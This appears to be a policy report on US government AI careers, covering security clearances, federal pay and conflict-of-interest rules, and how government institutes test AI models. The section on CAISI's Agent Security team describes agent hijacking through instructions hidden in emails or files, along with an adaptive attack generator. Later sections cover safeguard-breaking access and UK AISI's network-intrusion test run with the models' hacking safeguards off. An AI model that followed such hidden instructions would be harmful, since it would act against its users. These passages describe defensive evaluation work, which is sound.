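An agency that refuses a clearance must normally explain why in writing and let the person reply, use a lawyer and appeal to a panel. Contractors have a separate system under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), in which they can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Decisions by these judges are public, with names removed, so applicants can look up how the judges treated similar problems. An employer can withdraw a job offer while the case is open, which may end the process without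 any decision to appeal.

### Continuous vetting

Until the early 2020s, agencies reinvestigated people with clearances every several years. Agencies now enrol clearance holders in continuous vetting, in which computers continually check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to possible problems. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors in April, though they must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years.

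DCSA estimates that the new system finds problems three years earlier in high-risk posts and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting. The system produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per hundred people each quarter, or one a year for every 22 people.

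Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, told Congress that the number of those alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by spring 2025. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) also describes repeated delays to the computer system meant to handle them. An open alert can stop a contractor from moving to a new project, and ClearanceJobs reports that companies have no reliable timetable for when the government will resolve one.

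### Why published waiting times disagree

In mid-2026 the average contractor waited 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance: 20 for initiation, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A first Secret clearance took 197 days (21, 59 and 117 for the same stages). At about the same time, the Performance Accountability Council published figures of 60 and 40 days, but these measure something different, so both sets can be right.

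| Source and period | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk | People | Cases counted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs, mid-2026 | 243 days | 197 days | Defence contractors | All | Whole process |
| Performance Accountability Council, April–June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days | Everyone DCSA investigates at these levels | Fastest 90% | Investigation only |
| Performance Accountability Council, July–September 2025 | 220 days | 109 days | National security posts across government | Probably fastest 90% | Whole process |
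| Czyz, January–March 2025 | 206 days | Not given | First clearances across government | Fastest 90% | Whole process |

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases can make the average much shorter. Top Secret investigations averaged 97 days for all contractors, against 60 for the fastest 90% of DCSA's high-risk cases. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the slowest tenth would have had to average about 430 days to produce that gap. The groups do differ, so this is only an illustration. DCSA recently switched from reporting the fastest 90% of cases to reporting all of them, so the 243 days can't be compared with its older figures.

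Government-wide averages differ greatly from contractor averages, which ClearanceJobs attributes to the very large number of military recruits included in the government-wide figures. The contractor figures are more relevant to a civilian researcher applying to a defence company.

Faster investigations also help less if cases then wait for adjudication. For contractors in mid-2026, adjudication was the longest stage at both levels. Across government in mid-2025, investigation took longer than adjudication, at 168 days versus 40 for high-risk posts. The council's eventual target for the whole process is 75 days for high-risk posts and 40 for moderate-risk ones.

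Some of the older figures were wrong. The council's report repeats a finding that 86% of agencies' data on timeliness was inaccurate. That finding comes from GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), which covered only seven agencies and one quarter, April to June 2024. The GAO examined 42 timeliness statistics and found 36 inaccurate, 14 of them by at least 20%.

One mistake at DCSA caused 30 of the 36 errors. DCSA was supposed to remove the slowest tenth of cases by total time, then average each stage for the rest. Instead it removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. A case with a very long investigation but a quick adjudication could be left out of the investigation average even though it belonged there. This made every stage look faster than it was. For example, ODNI recorded 28 days for initiation at the General Services Administration when the correct figure was 36.

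The GAO did not choose the seven agencies to represent all the others, but the mistake affected the figures for about 95% of clearances from fiscal 2020 to 2024. DCSA says it corrected its method starting in October 2024. The official figures also left out the time applicants spent on the questionnaire, which could be as much as 15 days including corrections.

Even a correct average is a poor guide to one person's wait, because a simple case might take 90 days while one with foreign ties or debts takes 300. ClearanceJobs has asked DCSA to publish the full spread of waiting times every month, which would help applicants decide when to give notice or move house.

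### Starting work before the decision

Many people can start work before the final decision. An agency can make a preliminary determination once they pass a few quick checks, such as a fingerprint check and a review of their form, while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start this way. Thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 of these decisions in 2025, and each decision saved an estimated 132 days.

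The 80% figure may be unreliable because only about half of agencies had responded to the council's latest request for data, the council has little ability to check what they send, and agencies measure preliminary determinations in different ways. The figure also covers everyone who goes through vetting, including people in low-risk jobs who will never see classified information. In spring 2026, for instance, part of a jump in preliminary determinations came from the Department of Agriculture's most basic checks. The share among people waiting for a Top Secret clearance could therefore be much lower.

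New employees may also start work before they have access to classified information. Some receive an interim clearance, which gives limited access before the final decision, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency doesn't publish how many contractors get one or how quickly. Without an interim clearance, a new employee can do only unclassified work until the final decision, which may leave very little to do in an office where most files and meetings are classified.

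The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, and in June 2026 the homeland security secretary promised to fill about 600 jobs. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in September about 250 people had passed the agency's screening and been hired but were waiting for clearances. Most had probably not started work, since the headline of DiMolfetta (2026) is *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

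### An AI researcher with foreign ties and past cannabis use

Suppose a 32-year-old American AI researcher accepts a defence job that requires a Top Secret clearance. The researcher's spouse is an Indian citizen whose parents live in Bangalore. The researcher used cannabis most weekends as a student in California but stopped two years ago, and has written papers with colleagues in Toronto and Beijing.

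Marriage to a foreigner does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Under the guideline on foreign influence, the adjudicator must consider whether the marriage makes the applicant easier to pressure or manipulate. Much depends on the country and on what the spouse's relatives do. Parents who are retired teachers in Bangalore are a smaller concern than a brother in a foreign intelligence service. If the same parents lived in China, the case would probably be much harder, because the adjudicator must also consider whether a country is known to target Americans for secrets. Strong ties to the United States, such as long residence, close family and a home there, help the applicant's case.

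A researcher's ties to foreign colleagues are easier to explain if the work was open and the contact was occasional. A close friendship with a colleague in Beijing would need more explanation, and so would a salary or research grant from a Chinese university. The researcher should list these ties even if every paper is public, because failing to disclose a foreign association when required is itself a security concern.

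A researcher's past cannabis use in California counts against them even though the state allowed it, because it was illegal under federal law. But two years without cannabis, no drug-using habits to return to and a signed promise to abstain are all good evidence that they won't use it again. The promise has to be sincere. Telling an investigator that they might use cannabis again at a party would raise a new concern.

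In April the Justice Department (2026) moved some medical cannabis products into a less restricted legal category. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants?* (2026) explains that the clearance guideline on drugs covers all five federal categories, so current cannabis use still disqualifies an applicant, even for medical reasons in a state that allows it.

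Lying would probably be the worst mistake. If the researcher left the cannabis off the form and a former roommate mentioned it, the dishonesty would be a serious problem, even though the drug use was a small one. Someone who realises they have forgotten something should correct the form before an investigator raises it.

This researcher would have a reasonable chance of approval, but would probably wait longer than average. It would be sensible to keep their current job until they have a firm start date, and to ask the new employer what work they can do before the clearance arrives. RAND, a research institute, has published a toolkit that explains the guidelines to applicants, who can use it to prepare before accepting an offer.

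### What a clearance does to a career

The main benefit of a clearance is access, since an AI specialist without one can't see most intelligence on foreign AI programmes or work on many military systems. A clearance also makes changing jobs easier, because a new employer avoids most of the wait for vetting. In spring 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency needed about two days to approve the transfer of someone already vetted within the Defense Department.

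Transferring a clearance between agencies can be harder. The GAO has urged ODNI to address why some agencies don't trust others' clearance processes. A clearance also loses value after its holder leaves government. Under the current reforms, someone who has been out for more than five years must go through initial vetting again.

Clearance holders also have obligations outside the office. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* lists a separate directive, SEAD-3, on what they must report. They generally need approval before a private trip abroad and must report close or continuing relationships with foreigners. This can mean a lot of paperwork for a researcher used to international conferences and foreign co-authors, and some invitations will come too late to accept.

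The duty to protect secrets lasts for life. A former official can't describe classified work to a new employer or discuss classified information that has leaked to the press. Someone who spends four years on classified AI evaluations may leave with no publications from that time and little they can show a university hiring committee.

Many clearance holders agree to prepublication review, which means submitting certain writing to the government before anyone else sees it. The standard agreement for access to sensitive compartmented information requires this for work that touches on that information, even after the person leaves. Some agencies ask for more. For example, an older Office of the Director of National Intelligence policy that the Federation of American Scientists analysed covered unclassified information that might be "otherwise sensitive", and restricted informal conversations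 with the press as well as prepared remarks.

The penalty for skipping prepublication review can be severe even if no secret gets out. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all of his profits.

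Supporters of prepublication review argue that former officials often can't judge what is still sensitive, and that a seemingly harmless detail may reveal something when combined with others. That is a fair point about intelligence sources. But delay alone can keep an expert out of a public debate, and an agency that reviews criticism of its own programmes has a conflict of interest. A researcher who mainly wants to warn the public about AI risks may do better in an unclassified job.

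### What courts will review

A person who loses a clearance has little chance of getting a court to restore it. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, a clearance because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not decide whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one and followed the proper procedure, and whether a transfer to another post was feasible.

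The court reasoned that the president controls access to national security information, and that predicting who might betray a secret takes expertise judges lack. This lets agencies bypass normal job protections. An ordinary career official can make an agency defend a dismissal for poor work, but if the agency withdraws the official's clearance, the board can't examine its reasons.

*Egan* leaves some room for constitutional claims against the government, and several recent disputes are about how much. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances still held by about 50 former intelligence officials. They had signed a 2020 letter suggesting Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led CISA and rejected Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020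 election. The order also suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, and Krebs resigned within days.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicising or leaking intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA who worked on AI. Gabbard did not publish evidence against each person.

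The administration argues in its defence that a clearance is a privilege, that former officials rarely need one, and that it had to punish the misuse of intelligence for political ends. Presidents of both parties have also restricted their opponents' access. In 2021, President Biden stopped Trump from receiving the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually get. But losing briefings does not end a former president's career, as losing a clearance usually does for someone whose job depends on classified work.

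Trial judges have intervened when the loss of a clearance looked like punishment for speech or legal work. In 2025 they struck down presidential orders that penalized four law firms, in part by suspending their lawyers' clearances. That December, a judge temporarily blocked the government from revoking the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because the government had skipped the usual individual review. Higher courts can overturn or narrow such rulings, and few people who lose a clearance will have a presidential order as evidence of the motive. If an agency follows the normal steps and cites a security concern, an official would find it much harder to show a political motive.

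## Pay and conflicts of interest

An AI specialist who leaves a large technology company for the US government usually takes a pay cut. They may also have to sell shares or avoid work that could affect the shares' value.

### Grade, step and locality

Salary on the General Schedule depends on an employee's grade, step and place of work. Each grade has ten steps, and employees move up mainly through length of service. The agency adds a locality payment to reflect local wages. OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) lists these payments at 17.06% to 46.34% across 58 areas.

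NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists a basic salary of $107,446 for the first step of GS-14. Washington's locality payment of 33.94% raises that to $143,913, and San Francisco's 46.34% raises it to $157,236.

By law, salary plus locality pay can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees. That cap is $197,200 in 2026. Without it, someone at the top of GS-15 in San Francisco would earn about $240,400. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) shows a GS-15 in Washington reaching the cap at step 6. In San Francisco, a GS-15 reaches it at step 3, normally two years after starting at step 1, and a GS-14 reaches it at step 9, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026). Promotion may therefore not raise the pay of an experienced GS-14 in San Francisco.

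CAISI's salaries follow the same scale, although NIST has its own pay bands and ties raises to performance. In December 2025 NIST advertised a post for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200. NIST's *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models* (2026), a February listing, offers $121,785 to $197,200. That range runs from the bottom of GS-13 in Washington to the cap. It is wide because the advertisement covers two bands, so a recent PhD can probably expect an offer nearer the bottom.

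The scale is also rising slowly. General Schedule salaries went up 1% in January 2026, and locality percentages stayed at their 2025 levels. In August President Trump proposed no raise for most federal staff in 2027 and 3.8% for law enforcement. He wrote to the House speaker that this would not hurt recruitment or retention (Wagner (2026), *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*), but federal workers warned of a retention crunch (Rogelberg (2026), *'Critical employees will begin to retire'*).

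### Ways to pay more than the cap

Several authorities let agencies exceed $197,200, but most cover few people or require a special case for each post.

| Type of post | Salary in 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, GS-13 to GS-15, Washington | $121,785 to $197,200 | Level IV cap |
| Senior Executive Service | $151,661 to $228,000 | No locality pay |
| Senior-level and scientific or professional posts | $151,661 to $228,000 | No locality pay |
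| Critical position pay | Up to $253,100, or more with OPM's approval | 800 posts across the government |
| Critical position pay for national security investment | Up to $400,000 | 400 of those 800 posts |

For executives and scientific staff, the $228,000 maximum applies only if OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system. Otherwise the maximum is $209,600. DARPA and the other defence bodies that hire under section 4092 have separate authority to pay above the ordinary scale.

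Critical position pay is the most promising of these for an AI office. An agency has to show that a post needs an extremely high level of expertise, that an important mission depends on it, and that higher pay is necessary to recruit or keep an exceptionally qualified person. Agencies have rarely used the authority since Congress created it in 1990. In August 2026 OPM removed some of the obstacles. Agencies no longer have to prove "exceptional circumstances" to pay up to $253,100, and OPM's director, rather than the president, now approves anything higher. Kupor (2026) tells agencies to make full use of the authority in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*.

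OPM reviews each authorisation for extra pay every year, and an employee who was warned in advance that the agency could cut the rate can't appeal if it does. The agency must also fund the extra pay from its own budget. Half of the 800 places may go to people who arrange government investments in industries such as critical minerals and semiconductors. *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (Kupor, 2026) lists the Commerce Department among the agencies that will hire them. The $400,000 rate is for these dealmakers and the specialists who support them, so a model tester elsewhere in the department would need a separate approval.

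Agencies can supplement salaries with performance bonuses and with recruitment and retention incentives. In September 2026 OPM made it easier for agencies to give top performers $25,000, though it had also limited how many staff could receive the two highest ratings that year (Newhouse (2026), in *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?*). For most General Schedule staff, salary and bonuses together cannot exceed $253,100 a year.

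### What AI companies pay

Median pay for software engineers in the AI industry is above $500,000, more than two and a half times the 2026 federal cap, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote the paper in March 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Their figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay.

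Levels.fyi normally adds salary, shares and bonuses together, while the federal cap covers salary alone, so the gap in salary is smaller than the gap in total pay. Shares can also fall in value, and employees of a private company may wait years for a chance to sell them. Federal staff receive a pension, which most technology companies don't offer. The same paper mentions a reported $1.5 billion offer from Meta, but that is no guide to what an ordinary researcher would give up.

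Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. Its employees can now see what their shares are worth each day, and can sell them once any post-flotation restrictions end. They can also calculate much more easily how much they would lose by leaving before they receive more shares.

### When an official's shares are a problem

The main conflict-of-interest law for federal officials is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take a personal and substantial part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or any organisation the official is negotiating with for a job. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or five if the official acted wilfully.

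The restriction applies only to matters that focus on particular companies or an identifiable group of them. An official with Anthropic shares could not help decide whether an agency buys Anthropic's models, and probably could not work on a security rule for the handful of companies that build frontier models. The official could work on a general plan for science education, even though AI companies might eventually gain from it.

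The ethics rules have long exempted small holdings in publicly traded companies. The usual limit is $15,000 when a matter involves specific companies, and the limits are higher for general rules. Shares in private companies don't qualify, so before November 2026 even a small stake in Anthropic could require an official to withdraw from a matter. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their size.

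An official with a larger holding has two main options, recusal and divestment. Recusal means taking no part in the matter, including by informally advising colleagues. It works well if the conflict comes up rarely, but a model tester who had to recuse from every matter involving a large AI company would have little to do. Divestment means selling the shares, and an agency can require it when recusal would keep someone from the central duties of the job. An agency may also grant a waiver, as the White House did for David Sacks, if it decides the interest is too small to affect the person's work.

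Officials who have to sell shares can face a large tax bill. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which defers the capital gains tax. The official must get the certificate before the sale and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax falls due when they sell the new investment. Special government employees can't get a certificate.

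Agencies ask staff to declare their holdings to find conflicts of interest. NIST requires its evaluators of biological AI to renew their confidential disclosure every year, while senior officials file public reports.

For a year after leaving a company, a new official should normally stay out of contracts, investigations and similar matters in which that company is a party, even if they have sold their shares in it. The agency can authorise them to take part.

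### An engineer with vested and unvested shares

Suppose an Anthropic engineer takes a two-year post testing models at CAISI. The engineer's salary is $300,000 at Anthropic and would be $197,200, the federal maximum, at CAISI. They own 10,000 vested shares, which they keep if they leave. Another 6,000 are unvested, and the engineer will receive them over the next two years only by staying at Anthropic. For simplicity, the share price in this example stays at $100.

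The vested shares are worth $1 million. If the engineer bought them for $20 each by exercising stock options, selling would produce a gain of $800,000. At the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, the tax would be about $190,000. A certificate would let the engineer defer the tax and invest that money. At a return of 5% a year, it would earn about $41,000 over four years, before tax. The certificate would be worth much less to someone who received the shares as stock units, because the law taxes those as wages when they are received. If the shares were worth $100 each on that day, selling them at $100 would produce no gain to defer.

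The unvested shares matter more. An engineer who resigns normally loses them, so the full cost of two years in government would be:

- $205,600 in salary
- $600,000 in unvested shares

Critical position pay at $253,100 would reduce this loss of $805,600 by only $111,800, or about 14%. Even if Congress raised federal salaries considerably, most of the gap would remain unless the share price had collapsed. The company could offer new shares when the engineer returned, but a promise to do so made before or during the government job would itself create a financial interest under section 208.

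If the company took part in US Tech Force, the engineer could take unpaid leave and might keep the unvested shares, under the Justice Department's March 2026 opinion. The loss would fall to $205,600, but the engineer would be much less useful to CAISI because they could not test Anthropic's models. They would still be an Anthropic employee, and section 208 would treat the company's financial interests as their own. They also could not sell shares they had not yet received, so neither divestment nor a certificate would help. Testing a competitor's models could also be a problem if a bad result would clearly win business for Anthropic.

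For a job evaluating frontier models, resigning and selling therefore avoids conflicts of interest much better than taking leave, but it costs this engineer almost four times as much. Taking leave suits work that has little to do with the company, such as repairing a benefits agency's computer systems.

### Whether pay is the main obstacle

Most personnel chiefs surveyed by the CHCO Council in January 2026 named pay as a leading barrier to hiring digital specialists. The engineer's arithmetic makes this plausible, but other evidence suggests that pay is only one of several obstacles, and often not the main one.

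Salvador and colleagues report that Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. By mid-November 2026, about 500 recruits were working for agencies. An expression of interest takes little effort, and many of these people may have been unqualified. Even so, the programme clearly had plenty of people willing to consider a federal salary. The numbers don't show how many had worked at a frontier AI company, where the financial sacrifice is greatest.

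Higher salaries would not have helped CAISSI recruit in the autumn of 2026, because none of its teams was hiring. The centre's budget limits its staffing more than the pay scale does. If it spent its entire $10 million a year on salaries at the federal cap, with nothing left for benefits or computing, it could employ about 50 people. Raising salaries to $400,000 without increasing the budget would reduce that number to 25.

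Salvador and colleagues argue that pay caps and divestment rules make the government uncompetitive, but also write that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and its resemblance to a start-up. If so, a government office with an important job and the freedom to do it well could attract some people at a much lower salary. They also cite a 2024 federal survey in which only 47% of employees believed that their workplace recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way, a problem that raising everyone's pay would not fix.

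The departures of 2025 had little to do with company salaries. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* reports that the government dismissed recent AI hires who were on probation and lost specialists who had spent years persuading officials to modernise. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the administration's cost-cutting effort. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies.

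Pay is probably the main obstacle for a small group of senior researchers with large holdings of unvested shares. For recent graduates and academics, a post near the cap may even be a raise, and they have more reason to worry about job security than about pay. An office that needs two or three people from frontier companies should therefore request critical position pay for those posts, but one that can't fill its junior posts should look first at its budget and hiring process.

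### Limits after leaving office

Section 207 of title 18 restricts what former officials may say to the government on someone else's behalf. An official who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific companies may never try to influence the government for another party in that matter. For example, a CAISI employee who negotiated an agreement to test one developer's models could not later represent the developer in a dispute about that agreement. For matters that were only under an official's responsibility during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years.

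Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf to seek action on almost any matter. The ban covers officials whose basic pay is at least $197,220 in 2026 (86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule). Locality pay doesn't count, so General Schedule staff fall well below the threshold. Someone who received critical position pay of $253,100 would probably be above it, because OPM treats that rate as basic pay for most purposes.

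Section 207 doesn't stop anyone from taking a job with an AI company. A former official can start the day after leaving government and advise the company privately on how to deal with the agency, as long as they don't reveal protected information or make the prohibited contacts themselves. The section also exempts purely scientific or technical information supplied under procedures the agency accepts, which could let a former tester explain a new model's behaviour to CAISI.

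### Expertise and capture

When people move between companies and government, agencies gain knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere. Nearly everyone who knows how to train a frontier model learned it at a few companies, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. People with this experience can also tell when a company's account of its own technology is misleading, which helps an agency that depends on voluntary cooperation. Kupor argues for much more exchange in both directions.

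Critics fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials who went to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Writing for the group, Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that companies hire former officials to obtain weak regulation and lucrative contracts.

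The count shows substantial movement from government to industry, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many senior officials left and what the 98 now do. Amazon and Meta have many jobs that involve neither AI nor lobbying. The group acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. A list of later employers also can't show whether anyone treated a company leniently while in office.

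Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, studied 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who oversee an agency's own use of AI. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* describes one example of this continuity. After 15 years in federal service, including time as the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Travis Hoppe took the same title at GroundVue, a company that uses AI to help city and county leaders analyse public meetings.

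The finding is some evidence against the idea that officials treat these posts mainly as a way into industry. It is much weaker evidence against capture, since someone who came from a technology company and returned to one would also count as continuing an existing career. With only 27 people, each person changes a percentage by nearly four points. Chief AI officers mostly manage how their agencies use AI, so the result may not apply to people who write chip export rules or test unreleased models. Career histories also can't show whether the posts led to people's later jobs, because agencies tend to choose chief AI officers who were already doing well in the field.

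Conflict-of-interest law requires an official who is negotiating for a job with an AI company to stop working on matters that affect it, but an official who only expects to apply next year can continue. That official may avoid offending a likely employer, or may regulate strictly to show their knowledge of the rules that companies will later pay them to explain. Both are plausible, and a good reference from either kind of official would look much the same.

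The risk from a conflict of interest depends heavily on the job. An engineer from industry who builds testing software has little opportunity to favour a former employer, especially if colleagues can repeat the tests. An official who decides which companies receive a licence or a contract has much more opportunity. Agencies can get most of the expertise with less risk by hiring people from industry for technical work and leaving the final decision to someone who has no shares in the companies and no plans to join them.

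## Government institutes that test AI models

A few governments have set up institutes where engineers and scientists measure what AI models can do. These institutes get access to unreleased models by negotiating with the companies that build them. They usually can't compel a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

ABC News contrasts AI testing with the work of the US car-safety regulator, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards that carmakers must meet. An AI testing institute can run tests and publish the data, but companies are free to ignore its standards.

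Private evaluators test many of the same models. Irregular, a security company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, against 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. A government institute can do similar work with help from intelligence agencies, and it doesn't need AI companies as customers, but politicians set its budget and can stop it from publishing.

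### CAISSI's teams and agreements

CAISI has six small teams. Besides the Cyber and Frontier Assessment teams, NIST lists a chemistry and biology team, which tests whether models can predict or design biological molecules. The Applied Systems team measures how much AI helps people in real work and checks whether popular benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. The Partnerships team manages agreements with companies and drafts guidance.

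The Agent Security team studies attacks on AI agents, such as "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent will read. To test agents against hijacking, staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Fixed security tests often make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Staff also wrote a program that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them.

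By March 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, had agreements with three frontier AI companies. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), these agreements provide access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can try to break a model's safeguards. Under other agreements, research organisations such as RAND and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, give the centre access to private benchmarks or data.

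CAISI also led a taskforce on AI and national security. Its members included the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the defence, energy and homeland security departments. A tester at CAISI could therefore work with a government expert on pathogens or nuclear weapons.

### How CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 without an agreement, because anyone can download the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), staff ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. A wrong setting can make a model look worse than it is, so they also checked that they could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on a set of difficult science questions.

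The testers used nine benchmarks in five fields, and committed to the set in advance so that they couldn't pick tests based on the results. Two of the nine were not public, which made it unlikely that the model had seen the answers in training. In one of these two, PortBench, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. For tasks where the model acted as an agent, the testers gave every model the same tools and the same limit on how much text it could process. The agent software came from Inspect, a free testing toolkit made by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

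| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Expert science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Princeton maths contest, 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method for marking exams in which some questions are harder than others. The testers treat each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

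p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. The testers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

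CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models only two months old. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks. CAISI also found that the model was cheaper to run than the most comparable American one, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

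The eight-month figure depends on giving the five fields equal weight. The leading models all scored above 90% on the maths tests, so those tests barely separated them. Most of the gap came from hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles is also partly an estimate, because the testers ran only some of the puzzles.

Readers might also suspect CAISI of bias, since part of its mission is to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The best check is a separate test by Britain's AISI, which found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is smaller than the one CAISI found, but AISI tested only hacking. The two institutes roughly agree on GLM-5.2. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking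 skills matched those of a model released four months earlier.

### How UK AISI tested OpenAI's models on a simulated network

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. A model must break into a simulated company network without human help. The institute spent five months designing and building the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier simulations contained a weakness for models to find, but the builders knew of none in this one.

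OpenAI gave the institute a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
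| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect what the public versions will do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Twelve successes are also a small sample, since a model that fails one run in five would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the improvement between models is the most reliable finding.

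The results supported OpenAI's judgement that both successful models had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had announced that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra when it released the model in mid-November, about two weeks before the institute published its results. The test gave outsiders a reason to believe the company's rating, but it did not stop the release. The National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organisations to reassess their defences.

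### Staff, money and publication

| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| Staff | Six small teams | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) |
| Yearly budget | $10 million (November 2026) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million planned |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
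| Model reports since June 2026 | Mostly on Chinese models | On American and Chinese models |

UK AISI says it also has priority access to government supercomputers and gives grants to outside researchers. DSIT had planned to cut its basic budget slightly, to £60 million a year until 2029/30. But HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread evenly over those four years, the new money would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

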